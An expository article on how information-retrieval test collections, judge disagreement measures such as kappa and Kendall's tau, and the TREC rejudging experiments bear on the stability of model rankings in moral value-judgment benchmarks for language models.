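# Building value-judgment benchmarks with the lessons of information retrieval test collections

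## What are test collections and value-judgment benchmarks?

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that studies how to find documents that meet someone's need for information. Its products include library catalogues and web search engines. Since the 1960s, its researchers have compared search systems using test collections, which are fixed sets of documents, search topics and relevance judgments. Every system searches the same documents for the same topics, and a system scores well if the documents near the top of its results are those a human judge marked as relevant.

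A value-judgment benchmark applies much the same method to AI models. It is a fixed set of scenarios, with human judgments or criteria attached, that researchers use to score language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and reply in ordinary language). The scenarios raise moral or other evaluative questions, such as whether someone is wrong to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school.

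In both fields, the answer key consists of human opinions, and the people who supply them disagree. In *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, an overview of the 2025 round of information retrieval's main evaluation exercise, Soboroff and Awad (2026) call relevance "inherently subjective" and add that even a single judge will decide differently at different times. Voorhees (2000) stated in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* that, since individual judgments vary widely, modest changes in them should not affect the order in which a test collection ranks two systems. Retrieval researchers have worked on that requirement for decades, much longer than builders of value-judgment benchmarks have faced it.

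### Documents, topics and relevance judgments

A test collection has three parts, which have changed little since the first collections. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, describes them as a set of documents, each with an identifier; a set of topics; and a list showing which documents are relevant to which topics. A topic states what a searcher wants to know, usually in much more detail than a search engine query. One topic from the 1990s is titled "Impact of foreign textile imports on U.S. textile industry", followed by a one-sentence description and a paragraph explaining that the impact may be good or bad and that dyeing, spinning and textile research all count as part of the industry.

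To test a system, a researcher loads the documents, submits the topics one by one and collects the ranked lists it returns. The output of one system on all the topics is a run. The label set ("qrels" in retrieval papers) is the complete set of judgments used to score every run. The person who makes the judgments is the judge ("assessor" in retrieval papers, "annotator" or "rater" in machine learning).

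Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, built the collection that set the pattern for later ones. He wanted to compare methods of indexing scientific papers. For his second collection, as Sanderson recounts, he took about 200 recent papers and wrote to their authors, asking what question each paper had tried to answer. The authors also rated their own references for relevance to that question on a scale of 1 to 5. Cleverdon's students then checked every document against every question and sent any others that might be relevant to the authors, who made the decision. The finished collection had 1,400 documents and 225 questions, with judgments covering all of them.

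Cleverdon kept the judging under central control because he had seen the trouble that separate judging caused. In the 1950s two groups compared their cataloguing systems on 15,000 entries and 98 requests, and each group made its own relevance judgments. The two sets of judgments were quite different because one group took a more liberal view of relevance than the other.

Judging every document for every topic kept the early collections small. Of six widely used test collections from the 1960s and early 1970s that Sanderson lists, five held 1,400 documents or fewer, and the largest held 11,571. By the mid-1970s, commercial services were searching hundreds of thousands of documents. Test collections reached a larger scale with the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run every year since 1992. NIST sends documents and topics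 to research groups around the world, and the groups send back runs. Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*, says a standard collection has 800,000 to a million documents and 50 topics, which makes far too many document-topic pairs for anyone to judge them all.

TREC limits the amount of judging through pooling, in which judges look only at the documents that participating systems ranked near the top, usually the first 100 from each run. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant, which could be unfair to a later system that finds relevant documents there. Even with pooling, judges made about 73,000 decisions a year in TREC's first eight years, or about 75 working days of judging a year.

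The same person normally writes a topic and judges which documents are relevant to it. Most of NIST's judges are retired intelligence analysts. In the early years, they were told to count a document as relevant if any part of it was, however small. Sanderson reports that when Eero Sormunen rejudged documents for 38 of the topics on a finer scale, he found about half of the relevant ones only marginally relevant. TREC judges now generally use several grades of relevance.

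Ranking documents for a fixed topic captures only part of what people do when they search. Voorhees (2019), in *The Evolution of Cranfield*, argues that the method succeeded largely because of its limitations. The ranking task is close enough to real searching to be informative, and abstract enough to be inexpensive and to serve many purposes. Researchers can also reuse the labels to score systems built after the judging was done, which matters a good deal for AI benchmarks.

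### How a run gets its score

Most retrieval scores are based on two quantities, precision and recall. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. Because systems return long ranked lists, researchers often compute precision at a cut-off. For instance, precision at 10 is the share of the first ten documents that are relevant.

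Average precision also takes account of the order. It is the sum of the precision at the rank of each relevant document the system found, divided by the number of relevant documents for the topic, so missed documents count as zero. If a topic has five relevant documents and a system finds three of them, at ranks 1, 3 and 5, the precision at those ranks is 1, 2/3 and 3/5, and the average precision is 0.45. If the same three documents were at ranks 6, 9 and 10, the average precision would be 0.14, although precision at 10 is 0.3 in both cases. Mean average precision, or MAP, is the mean of average precision over all topics.

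Neither measure has a place for grades of relevance. For those, researchers commonly use normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which Kalervo Järvelin and Jaana Kekäläinen devised. Each document contributes its grade, divided, from the second place downwards, by the base-2 logarithm of its rank:

DCG = grade at rank 1 + the sum, over ranks i = 2, 3, …, of (grade at rank i) / log₂(i)

Dividing this total by the total for the best possible order gives nDCG, a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Sanderson, five documents graded 2, 1, 2, 0 and 1, in that order, total 4.7. The best order would total 5.1, so nDCG is about 0.9. A worse ranking, with the grades in the order 1, 0, 2, 1 and 2, scores about 0.7.

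### Agreement between judges, agreement between rankings

Retrieval researchers often express the agreement between two judges as overlap: the items that both call relevant, divided by the items that at least one of them calls relevant. Machine-learning papers more often report Cohen's kappa. It corrects the plain rate of agreement for the amount that two judges would reach by chance, given how often each of them says yes:

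kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose two judges each answer yes or no for the same 100 items. Both say yes to 32 items and both say no to 33. The first judge alone says yes to 18, and the second alone to 17. They agree on 65 of the 100 items. At least one judge says yes to 67 items, so their overlap is 32/67, or 0.48. Since each judge says yes about half the time, they would agree on about half of the items by chance, and kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30.

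Those numbers are realistic for moral questions. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports the same 65% raw agreement and kappa of 0.30 between two of its three judges on which of two actions was preferable in 100 everyday dilemmas. The difficulty lay more in the moral question than in the judges. When all three judged what would be good for the person described in the dilemma, their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.92.

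Overlap and kappa can differ greatly. If the example included another 900 items that both judges reject, overlap would stay at 0.48, but raw agreement would rise to 0.97 and kappa to 0.63, even though the judges would agree no more than before on the items that either of them thought relevant. The larger example is closer to retrieval, where nearly every document is irrelevant to any given topic. An overlap figure from a retrieval experiment is therefore not directly comparable to a kappa from a moral benchmark.

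Whether two judges agree is a separate matter from whether their judgments put the systems in the same order. For the latter the usual measure is Kendall's tau, a statistic for comparing two rankings of the same things. One goes through every possible pair of systems. A pair is concordant if both rankings place the same system ahead, and discordant if they differ. Then

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

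Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Ten systems form 45 pairs. If two neighbours swap places, one pair becomes discordant and tau is 43/45, or 0.96. If the first and last systems swap, each also changes order with the eight systems in between, so 17 pairs are discordant and tau falls to 0.24.

Ellen Voorhees of NIST proposed treating two rankings as equivalent if their tau is 0.9 or more, and many others adopted the convention. For ten systems, this allows at most two discordant pairs, because a third would lower tau to 0.87. The convention is a rule of thumb, and tau has known weaknesses. For example, a swap at the bottom of the table lowers tau as much as a swap at the top.

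### Three forms of value-judgment benchmark

*Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 datasets for testing the moral judgment of language models. It separates the scenario (the situation to judge) from the label (the judgment on it) and traces each to its source: the web, laypeople, scholars or another language model. The vast majority of the datasets go back to three earlier ones, ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101, whose makers relied mainly on Reddit and crowdsourcing. Nine of the 45 datasets name a moral theory without elaborating, and eight more specify no theoretical basis.

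Benchmarks take three main forms, which differ in what a model has to do to score well. In the oldest form, the model has to match a verdict. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples concerning justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. A model must predict the judgment that most people would make. ETHICS contains only clear-cut cases, since its makers threw out scenarios on which the judges agreed poorly. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart, likewise excluded examples with split evaluations. These exclusions leave a clean set of labels, but they also remove the cases where different judges could have changed the label.

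MoralChoice includes the contested cases. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues used it to test 28 language models on two sets of scenarios, where each scenario had two possible actions. For the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as "Should I stop for a pedestrian on the road?", three judges confirmed by majority vote that one action was clearly preferable. The 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, such as "Should I tell a white lie?", have no right answer. For these, the researchers measured how firmly a model chose and whether its choice stayed the same when the question was reworded. Only the low-ambiguity set therefore works as a verdict benchmark in the strict sense.

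The models in that test are long out of date, but its format is still used. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), three judges from a pool of five labelled each item, and the majority label served as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth".

A second form of benchmark compares a model's answers with the spread of human opinion instead of a single verdict. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 51,776 replies, an average of 32 per dilemma. They put each dilemma to a model as many times as there were human replies, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the model with the share from people. If 60% of the human verdicts and 90% of the model's are "acceptable", the gap is 0.30, and lower is better. The best single models averaged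 0.25. The gap was wider on dilemmas that split people almost evenly, about 0.34 for OpenAI's GPT models, because models tended to repeat one verdict, usually "acceptable".

Matching the overall share is one possible target of this kind. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also lists predicting how particular judges would label an item and reproducing how often pairs of judges disagree.

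In the third form, the model writes a free answer, which is then judged against criteria or by preference. *MoReBench* (2025), for example, uses criteria. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, with at least 20 for each scenario, and a second expert reviewed every list. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model decides which criteria a response meets. The response scores 100 if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones, and 0 if it does the reverse.

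The criteria concern the quality of the reasoning, such as whether it identifies the relevant considerations and explains how they bear on each other, and are meant to be neutral about the conclusion. To check this, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sides had almost the same average scores, 0.53 and 0.55.

Two experts who marked by hand which criteria a response had met agreed with a kappa of 0.75, far above the 0.30 for preferable actions in everyday dilemmas. This is encouraging, but part of the disagreement may have moved into the choice and wording of the criteria. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared human-written and model-written criteria in pairs that made the same moral point, and applied both to the same responses. The responses met the human-written version less often.

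Criteria can also come from outside the research team, as in *TenetBench* (2026), which measures answers in Russian against professional codes of ethics. Some benchmarks are hybrids, such as *D2VBench* (2026), in which the tested model answers an everyday dilemma in its own words and a second model matches the answer to a list of prepared options. Human judges have picked one of those options as the closest to universal values.

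In preference judging, a judge reads two answers to the same scenario and says which is better, without needing criteria. Retrieval researchers tried relative judgments early on. In one experiment that Sanderson cites, groups of judges agreed almost perfectly on the relative order of documents.

### How the parts correspond

| Test collection | Value-judgment benchmark | Verdict and distribution forms | Free-answer form |
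|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Scenario | Fixed in advance | Fixed in advance |
| Document | Candidate answer | One of a few listed options | A text that does not exist until a model writes it |
| Run | A model's answers | One choice per scenario, or many choices from repeated prompts | One written answer per scenario |
| Label set | Label set | A verdict, or a share of verdicts, for each scenario | Criteria and a decision on each answer, or preferences between answers |

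The verdict form fits the test collection model best because each scenario has only two options, so judges can assess every candidate answer, as at Cranfield, without pooling. However, a model gives only one verdict per scenario, so a disputed label can turn the whole item from right to wrong, whereas a search system returns many documents for a topic, and a disputed document is only one of several that affect its score.

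The distribution form has the same parts but treats disagreement differently. At TREC, a second judge's opinions would form an alternative label set. The benchmark by Russo and colleagues combines all the opinions into a single label set, so an alternative would have to come from a different group of people.

Free-form answers fit the mapping worst, because each new model produces answers that no judge has seen. Retrieval researchers had the same problem when search systems began to write summaries of their results. TREC's judges now list the "nuggets" that a good summary must contain and look for them sentence by sentence. Soboroff and Awad concede that this is laborious and does not produce reusable test collections, since there is no way to match a new text to the ones already judged. Fixed criteria solve part of the problem because they can be reused for the next model, but a person or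 another model must still decide whether each new answer meets them. Preferences are the least reusable, since a judgment that one answer is better than another does not establish how a third would compare with either.

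## Did search-system rankings hold when relevance judges disagreed?

Two cataloguing groups that judged relevance separately in the 1950s never finished their comparison. Saracevic (2008) recounts in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* that one group judged 2,200 documents relevant and the other 1,998. Even after each group reviewed the other's choices, they agreed on only 30.9%. Saracevic thinks everyone who ran a retrieval test afterwards learned to "never, ever use more than a single judge".

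Having one judge per topic ended such disagreements, but a different judge might still have changed how the systems ranked. To find out, researchers have to get other people to judge the same documents, then rescore every system. This is expensive, and Saracevic counted only seven such experiments up to 2008 and believed there were no others.

### Early experiments on small collections

*Relevance Assessments and Retrieval System Evaluation* (Lesk and Salton, 1968) was the earliest of the seven. Eight people wrote 48 queries for a collection of 1,268 abstracts in library and information science, and judged the abstracts against their own queries. Each person then judged the abstracts against six queries that someone else had written. This produced two label sets, one from the query writers and one from the other judges, with an overlap of about 0.30. Lesk and Salton combined these into two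 more sets, a union that counts an abstract as relevant if either judge accepted it and an intersection that counts it only if both did. Three configurations of the SMART search system ranked in the same order under all four label sets, and their average recall and precision did not vary significantly.

Three configurations can be ranked in only six orders, however, so two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. The union and intersection also depend on the label sets they combine. Cleverdon compared more configurations in a similar experiment in 1970. Three aerodynamics experts rejudged documents for 42 questions from his second Cranfield collection, and he used the new judgments to rank 19 ways of indexing the documents. The new rankings correlated with the original at 0.92, 0.92 and 0.94, according to Saracevic.

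In 1992 Robert Burgin compared a wider range of judges, using a collection of 1,239 documents on cystic fibrosis and 100 queries. The four label sets came from the researcher who wrote the query, nine other researchers, four postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer. Saracevic puts the overall agreement between them at 40%. Burgin scored six document representations, which are different ways of describing the same documents to a search system. He saw no noticeable differences in performance between the four label sets when he averaged over all the queries, but he saw many on individual queries. Any of the four sets could therefore have been used to pick the best representation overall, but different judges would have given different answers about where a representation failed.

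In two other experiments in Saracevic's list, the rankings changed with the relevance judgments. In 1979 Kazhdan compared one expert's judgments with those of a group of thirty on 60 queries in electrical engineering, and the order of seven document representations stayed the same with one exception. In 1996 Wallis and Thom compared two retrieval techniques under three label sets, which did not all put the same technique first. But they used only seven queries, and the two techniques had close scores.

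Critics were not satisfied with this evidence. In *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, Harter (1996) called for "thorough, rigorous, and extensive tests" of when varying judgments affect measured performance. TREC had also made the question more pressing, because its collections were hundreds of times larger than the ones in these experiments and its judges saw only a pool of documents for each topic.

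### The TREC-4 experiment

Voorhees's study was much larger than any before it. She published it as a conference paper (Voorhees, 1998) and then as a longer article (Voorhees, 2000), and many researchers have since adopted her method.

Her main material came from the 1995 round, TREC-4, which Harman describes in *Overview of the Fourth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-4)*. Each topic was a single sentence, such as a question about the chances of Quebec's separatists achieving independence. As usual, the topic's author judged its pool, which held 1,711 documents on average, about 130 of them relevant. Research groups submitted 33 runs on the full collection. Software built the queries automatically in 14 of these runs, and people contributed to the queries in the other 19.

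Two more judges then assessed each topic. They came from a group of 14 TREC assessors, according to NIST's *Experiment 1*, a slide from a talk on the study. From each pool, the new judges saw up to 200 documents that the first judge had marked relevant and 200 that the first judge had rejected. If there were more than 200 of either kind, NIST chose 200 at random. One of the 49 topics dropped out because a new judge found nothing relevant to it, leaving 48.

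Although the judges had similar backgrounds and worked under the same conditions, they disagreed a great deal. The first judge's overlap with the two new judges was 0.42 and 0.49, and the overlap among all three was only 0.30. Class notes on the article, *26-Sep Voorhees* (2013), describe an extreme case in which the first judge marked 133 documents relevant to Topic 219. One new judge rejected 78 of them. The other rejected all 133 and accepted only one document, which the first judge had rejected.

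Harman took a more positive view, calling the agreement in the same exercise "remarkably high". She reported that all three judges agreed on about 72% of the sampled documents, and that at least one of the new judges agreed with the first on 88%. Both descriptions are accurate, because raw agreement, unlike overlap, includes the documents that every judge rejects.

Webber and colleagues (2012) point out in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* that even the overlap figures overstate agreement across the whole pool. On average, the sample contained 91% of the documents the first judge had accepted but only 14% of those the first judge had rejected, so it missed most of the documents a new judge would have added.

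Suppose that, in a pool of 1,000 documents, both judges would accept 40, only the first would accept another 40, and only the second would accept another 50. The overlap is 40/130, or 0.31. A sample with 90% of the first judge's relevant documents and 14% of the rest would contain about 36 that both accept, 36 that only the first accepts, and 7 that only the second accepts. The overlap in the sample would be 36/79, or 0.46. When Webber and colleagues extrapolated from the real sample to the pool, the overlaps of 0.421 and 0.494 fell to 0.295 and 0.350.

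The sampling may also have made the rankings look steadier. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) explain in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* that documents the new judges did not see kept their original label in every label set. Most of the documents the first judge had rejected therefore stayed non-relevant, even if the new judges would have disagreed. The alternative label sets were probably closer to the original than they would have been after a full rejudging.

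### From three judges to thousands of label sets

Each topic had three judges, any of whom could have been its only judge. Voorhees therefore made each label set by picking one judge per topic, such as the first judge for Topic 202 and a new judge for Topic 203. Because the judges could be combined in many ways, she could compare many more than three rankings of the systems.

Each of the 48 topics has three judges' labels to choose from, so there are 3⁴⁸ possible label sets, or about 8 × 10²². Voorhees drew 100,000 of them at random and added three particular ones. She also made one label set from the union of all three judges' decisions and another from their intersection.

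She then ranked the runs by mean average precision under each label set and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. The mean tau was 0.938, above her threshold of 0.9. The 33 runs form 528 pairs, so two rankings ordered about 16 pairs differently on average.

The figure measures how far a ranking depends on which of three people happened to get each topic. This is reasonable to measure for a TREC collection, because a different assignment of judges would have been just as legitimate. The figure does not measure the effect of changing every judge at once, because two label sets drawn at random share a judge, and therefore have identical judgments, on about a third of the topics.

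Tau gives one number for a whole table of systems, and does not tell a reader whether a particular system's lead over its neighbour is safe. For this, Voorhees estimated a swap probability for each pair of systems. One counts the label sets under which system A scores higher and those under which system B does, and divides the smaller count by the total:

swap probability = min(label sets with A ahead, label sets with B ahead) / all label sets

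If system A scores higher than system B under 93,000 of 100,000 label sets, the swap probability is 0.07. The maximum is 0.5, when each system is ahead under half of the label sets. Voorhees plotted these probabilities against the difference between the two systems' average scores. Swaps did happen, but Saracevic describes their probability as relatively small.

The method is easy to transfer to a value-judgment benchmark if several people have judged each scenario and the benchmark's makers have kept their separate answers. The extra label sets can then be built from those answers, with no further judging. If a benchmark publishes only majority verdicts, its users can't build them.

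### Outside judges and a different task

All the TREC-4 judges came from the same group, so their agreement might have been unusually high. TREC-6, held in 1997, offered a way to check. While preparing its own run, a team from the University of Waterloo had judged more than 13,000 documents for the 50 topics. These judges had a different background from NIST's and, unlike them, searched with one query after another and judged the documents near the top of the results. They also used a middle grade, "iffy", which Voorhees counted as not relevant.

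The overlap between the Waterloo judges' relevance judgments and NIST's was about 0.33. The Waterloo team had not taken a random sample, so this figure can't be extrapolated to the full pool. Voorhees used the two groups' judgments to rank 74 runs and again concluded that the relative order was stable.

She left out topics with fewer than five relevant documents because average precision is erratic on them. If a topic has only one relevant document, moving that document from first place to second halves the score. Readers of the article objected to this omission in the class notes, with some reason. Real searches often have few good answers, and the omission removed cases in which changing the judge would have mattered most.

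Published summaries of Voorhees's work give different values of tau. The NIST slide *Consistency* gives 0.938, while Parry and colleagues list 0.890 beside topics that have a title, a description and a narrative paragraph. TREC-4 topics had only the description, so 0.890 almost certainly belongs to TREC-6 and 0.938 to TREC-4. One would expect the lower value when the judges come from two institutions and the label sets no longer share a third of their judgments. The 0.890 figure also falls just short of Voorhees's own threshold.

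According to the NIST slide, results were also similar with other query sets, measures and types of judge, and when a group judged relevance jointly instead of one person judging alone.

NIST repeated the resampling at TREC-8 in 1999 on question answering, a different task in which systems return answers instead of documents. Three judges assessed the answers to 198 questions. Choosing one judge per question gives 3¹⁹⁸ possible label sets, and NIST's *Judgment Sets ("Qrels")* records that NIST drew 100,003 of them. The researchers also made an adjudicated label set, which served as the gold standard, and made others by combining the judges' labels by majority, union and intersection.

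The rankings from 1,000 of the single-judge label sets had a mean tau of 0.963 with one another, according to NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings*, so two rankings differed on about 15 pairs of systems on average. The mean tau between each single-judge ranking and the adjudicated one was 0.956, or about 18 pairs. For ranking systems, then, three judges and an adjudication added little over one judge per question. Judges of factual answers may have had less to disagree about than judges of relevance, let alone of moral dilemmas.

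### A modern collection judged again

By 2025, test collections looked quite different from those Voorhees had studied. Parry and colleagues chose one of the most heavily used, from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track. It has 43 topics from Bing's query logs and about 8.8 million short passages to search. Each topic is only a query, such as "do goldfish grow", with no description of what the searcher wanted. Judges grade passages as perfectly relevant, highly relevant, related or non-relevant. The vague topics and fine grades both leave judges more room to disagree than they had in TREC-4, where judgments were yes-or-no.

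Eight retrieval researchers were the new judges, two for each topic. They rejudged all the passages that the original judges had graded as at least related, plus a sample of 100 non-relevant passages per judge, for an average of 1,125 judgments each. They knew that earlier grades existed but did not see them. They could look up unfamiliar subjects, but only in a search engine that Parry and colleagues had chosen so that the original judgments would not appear.

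Agreement between the original and new judges was low. On the four-grade scale, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.19 across the four pairs of new judges. Kappa rose to between 0.28 and 0.31 when Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to two. Two judges choosing between actions in everyday moral dilemmas had about the same agreement, 0.30, but the material is so different that the figures are only loosely comparable.

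The new judges agreed somewhat better with each other than with the original judges, with a kappa of 0.19 to 0.27 on four grades and 0.34 to 0.47 on two. They also tended to give lower grades than the original judges, so some of the disagreement seems to come from the circumstances of the judging and not only from personal opinion. But of the 800 passages sampled from those originally graded non-relevant, new judges gave 13% a higher grade, usually "related". This supports Webber and colleagues' point about TREC-4 that a second judge will find relevant items among those the first rejected.

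Parry and colleagues ranked the systems by nDCG over the first ten results and tested the ranking in two ways. First, following Voorhees, they drew 10,000 label sets that mixed the original judge's labels with those of the two new judges, which gave a mean tau of 0.897. Second, they compared the official ranking with rankings based only on combinations of the new judges' labels, which gave a mean tau of 0.879. Rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of a ranking, was 0.902 in the first test and 0.888 in the second.

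They concluded that the older finding still holds. That conclusion is reasonable, though both values of tau are slightly below 0.9 and the ranking was noticeably less stable for systems based on large language models.

Tau is easier to interpret as the share of system pairs that two rankings put in opposite order, which is (1 − tau)/2.

| Collection | Label sets compared | Mean tau | Pairs in opposite order |
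|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-4 | Random mixtures of three judges per topic | 0.938 | 3.1% |
| TREC-6 | NIST's judges and Waterloo's | 0.890 | 5.5% |
| TREC-8 question answering | Random mixtures of three judges per question | 0.963 | 1.8% |
| TREC-8 question answering | One judge per question and the adjudicated set | 0.956 | 2.2% |
| Deep Learning 2019 | Random mixtures of the original and two new judges | 0.897 | 5.2% |
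| Deep Learning 2019 | New judges only and the original | 0.879 | 6.1% |

Changing the judges thus reversed the order of roughly one pair of systems in 50 at best and one in 16 at worst. These rates are averages over all pairs, including systems so far apart that no plausible set of labels would reverse their order. Sanderson notes that a high tau is more likely when the scores cover a wide range, so rankings of a handful of AI models with nearly equal scores would probably be less stable.

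### Stable order, unstable scores

These experiments support a claim only about the order of systems, because the scores themselves depend on the judge. In the lecture slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees calls the absolute score "not meaningful", partly because it changes when the judge does. In the 2025 experiment, most systems had lower nDCG under the new judgments than under the original ones.

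Scores can change while the order of the systems holds, as the topic used to explain average precision shows. It has five relevant documents. System A finds three of them at ranks 1, 3 and 5 and scores 0.45. System B finds the same three at ranks 6, 9 and 10 and scores 0.14. If a second judge rejects the document that A put first and B put sixth, four relevant documents remain, and each system has found two of them. A's score falls to (1/3 + 2/5)/4, or 0.18, and B's to (1/9 + 2/10)/4, or 0.08. A loses more than half its score because one judge rejected one document, but it still ranks above B.

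For the same reason, a perfect score is not a sensible target. If one TREC-4 judge's accepted documents are scored as a search result against another judge's labels, precision and recall are both about 65%. Voorhees took this as a practical upper limit for a search system, since people agree with each other no better than that.

The limit is probably lower still. When two judges accept the same number of documents, precision and recall are equal. If we call that value p, the overlap is p/(2 − p). A p of 0.65 gives an overlap of 0.48, which fits the figures from the sample. The corrected overlaps of 0.295 and 0.350 from Webber and colleagues correspond to a p of only 0.46 and 0.52. On the full pool, a system that exactly reproduced one careful person's judgments would have precision and recall of about 0.5 when scored against another's.

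Voorhees also warns against comparing scores from different collections, even TREC-7 and TREC-8, which NIST built in consecutive years. A system that scores 0.30 on one and 0.35 on the other has not necessarily improved. To show progress, a researcher has to run the old and new systems on the same collection.

Reports on value-judgment benchmarks often make claims about both the order of models and their absolute scores. The claim that one model's moral verdicts are closer to people's than another's is about order, and the retrieval experiments give some reason to hope that such claims hold when the judges change. Russo and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.25 between the best single models and human opinion. That gap is an absolute score, and it could be much larger or smaller with a different group of people even if the order of the models stayed the same.

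## Why can rankings hold despite disagreement, and when do they break?

At TREC-4, two judges typically disagreed about more than half of the documents that either of them called relevant, yet changing the judges reversed the order of only about 3% of system pairs. Whether a ranking holds depends less on how much the judges disagree than on which systems their disagreements affect. Random disagreement is unrelated to which system produced an answer, so it hurts every system about equally. Systematic disagreement favours some systems, so even a fairly small amount can reverse the order of two systems. The algebra for both is simplest for a value-judgment benchmark of the verdict form, where every scenario has two options and a model is either right or wrong.

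### Random disagreement

Suppose that each scenario has a correct label, and that the judge records the wrong one with probability e, whatever the models answered. A model with true accuracy a can then earn a point in two ways. It can be right when the judge is right, or it can be wrong when the judge makes the same mistake. On average,

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

The measured gap between two models is therefore 1 − 2e times the true gap. As long as e is below 0.5, this multiplier is positive and the better model still scores higher on average. With e = 0.2, accuracies of 0.85 and 0.80 become 0.71 and 0.68, so the five-point gap shrinks to three points.

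An error rate of 0.2 is plausible. Two judges who each made independent mistakes at that rate would agree on 68% of items (0.8² + 0.2²). The two judges of everyday dilemmas in *Moral Safety in LLMs* agreed on 65%, which would imply an error rate of about 0.23 each if every item had a correct answer and all their disagreement came from random error.

The errors also put a ceiling on the scores. With e = 0.2, a perfect model would average only 0.80, and a model that reliably scored higher would have to be reproducing the judge's mistakes. Parry and colleagues found a similar ceiling in their 2025 rejudging, at an nDCG of about 0.81. The collection could no longer distinguish the best search systems from human judges.

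A smaller gap takes more scenarios to detect. Suppose two models differ on 15% of scenarios, with model A alone right on 10% and model B alone right on 5%. Count each scenario as +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these numbers is the gap g, and their variance is 0.15 − g². For the gap to equal two standard errors, the benchmark needs

n = 4(0.15 − g²) / g²

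scenarios. For the true gap of 0.05, that is 236. The label errors reduce g to 0.03 but leave the 15% unchanged, since two models that choose different options can't both match the label. The benchmark now needs 663 scenarios. With only 236, the worse model would come out ahead about 12% of the time, compared with about 2% if the labels were correct.

Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues (2018), in *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments*, derive a more general formula for search results. Their judges can have one accuracy on relevant documents, r, and another on non-relevant documents, q:

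measured precision = (1 − q) + (r + q − 1) × true precision

This is again a straight line, and it slopes upwards when r + q is more than 1. In that case, the expected order cannot change if the same two rates apply to every system.

The ranking can change if different judges mark different systems. Suppose a careless judge with e = 0.25 marks the better model from the example, and a careful one with e = 0.1 marks the worse. The models' measured accuracies are then 0.675 and 0.74, so the worse model ranks higher although neither judge favoured it. Verdict benchmarks avoid this problem because all models share one label set. A free-answer benchmark can have it if one team marked last year's models and another marks this year's.

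Goldberg and colleagues ran into a version of the problem at eBay when they tested whether the site's search engine had changed between two periods. Judges marked the top three results for a sample of queries from each period, and precision at 3 averaged 0.626 in one period and 0.639 in the other. A conventional test gave a p-value of 0.011, which would normally count as a real change. An in-house expert then rechecked 143 judgments and agreed with the judges on 73% of the documents the expert found relevant and 80% of the others. Correcting for these error rates raised the two precisions to 0.805 and 0.828, but it also raised the p-value to 0.84, mainly because the expert's sample contained only 59 relevant documents.

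That second p-value treats the uncertainty about the judges' error rates as separate for the two periods. If the rates were the same in both, whatever they were, the uncertainty would largely cancel out of the comparison and the original test would remain valid. But Goldberg and colleagues could not be sure that the same people judged both times.

Random errors can also reverse an order when they are more common on some scenarios than on others. Suppose only A is right on 10% of scenarios, which are hard and have an error rate of 0.4, and only B is right on another 5%, which are easy and have an error rate of 0.05. A's advantage shrinks from 10 points to 2 (0.10 × 0.2) and B's from 5 points to 4.5 (0.05 × 0.9), so B now leads by 2.5 points. This happens even though the judges favor neither model, because they make more errors on the hard scenarios, where A does better. Random errors can therefore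 be relied on to preserve the order only when error rates are roughly equal across the scenarios on which the models differ.

### Systematic disagreement

Now suppose that the judges make no mistakes, but belong to two camps. They agree on most scenarios. On a share s of them, which all concern white lies, one camp puts honesty first, the other puts kindness first, and they give opposite answers. Let u be a model's accuracy on the uncontested scenarios, and p the share of contested scenarios on which it sides with the honesty camp. Its score depends on whose labels the benchmark uses:

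score under the honesty camp = (1 − s)u + sp

score under the kindness camp = (1 − s)u + s(1 − p)

Take s = 0.3. Model A has u = 0.95 and p = 0.6, while model B has u = 0.93 and p = 0.5.

| | Honesty camp's labels | Kindness camp's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.845 | 0.785 |
| Model B | 0.801 | 0.801 |

A is ahead by 4.4 points under one label set and behind by 1.6 under the other. In general, A's lead over B is (1 − s)(u_A − u_B) plus s(p_A − p_B) under the honesty camp, and the same expression with a minus sign in the middle under the kindness camp. The two leads have opposite signs exactly when

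s|p_A − p_B| > (1 − s)|u_A − u_B|

In the example, 0.03 is greater than 0.014. With the same two models, the order would reverse if more than one in six scenarios were contested. If the models were equally accurate on the uncontested scenarios, any difference in how they answer the contested ones would be enough to reverse it.

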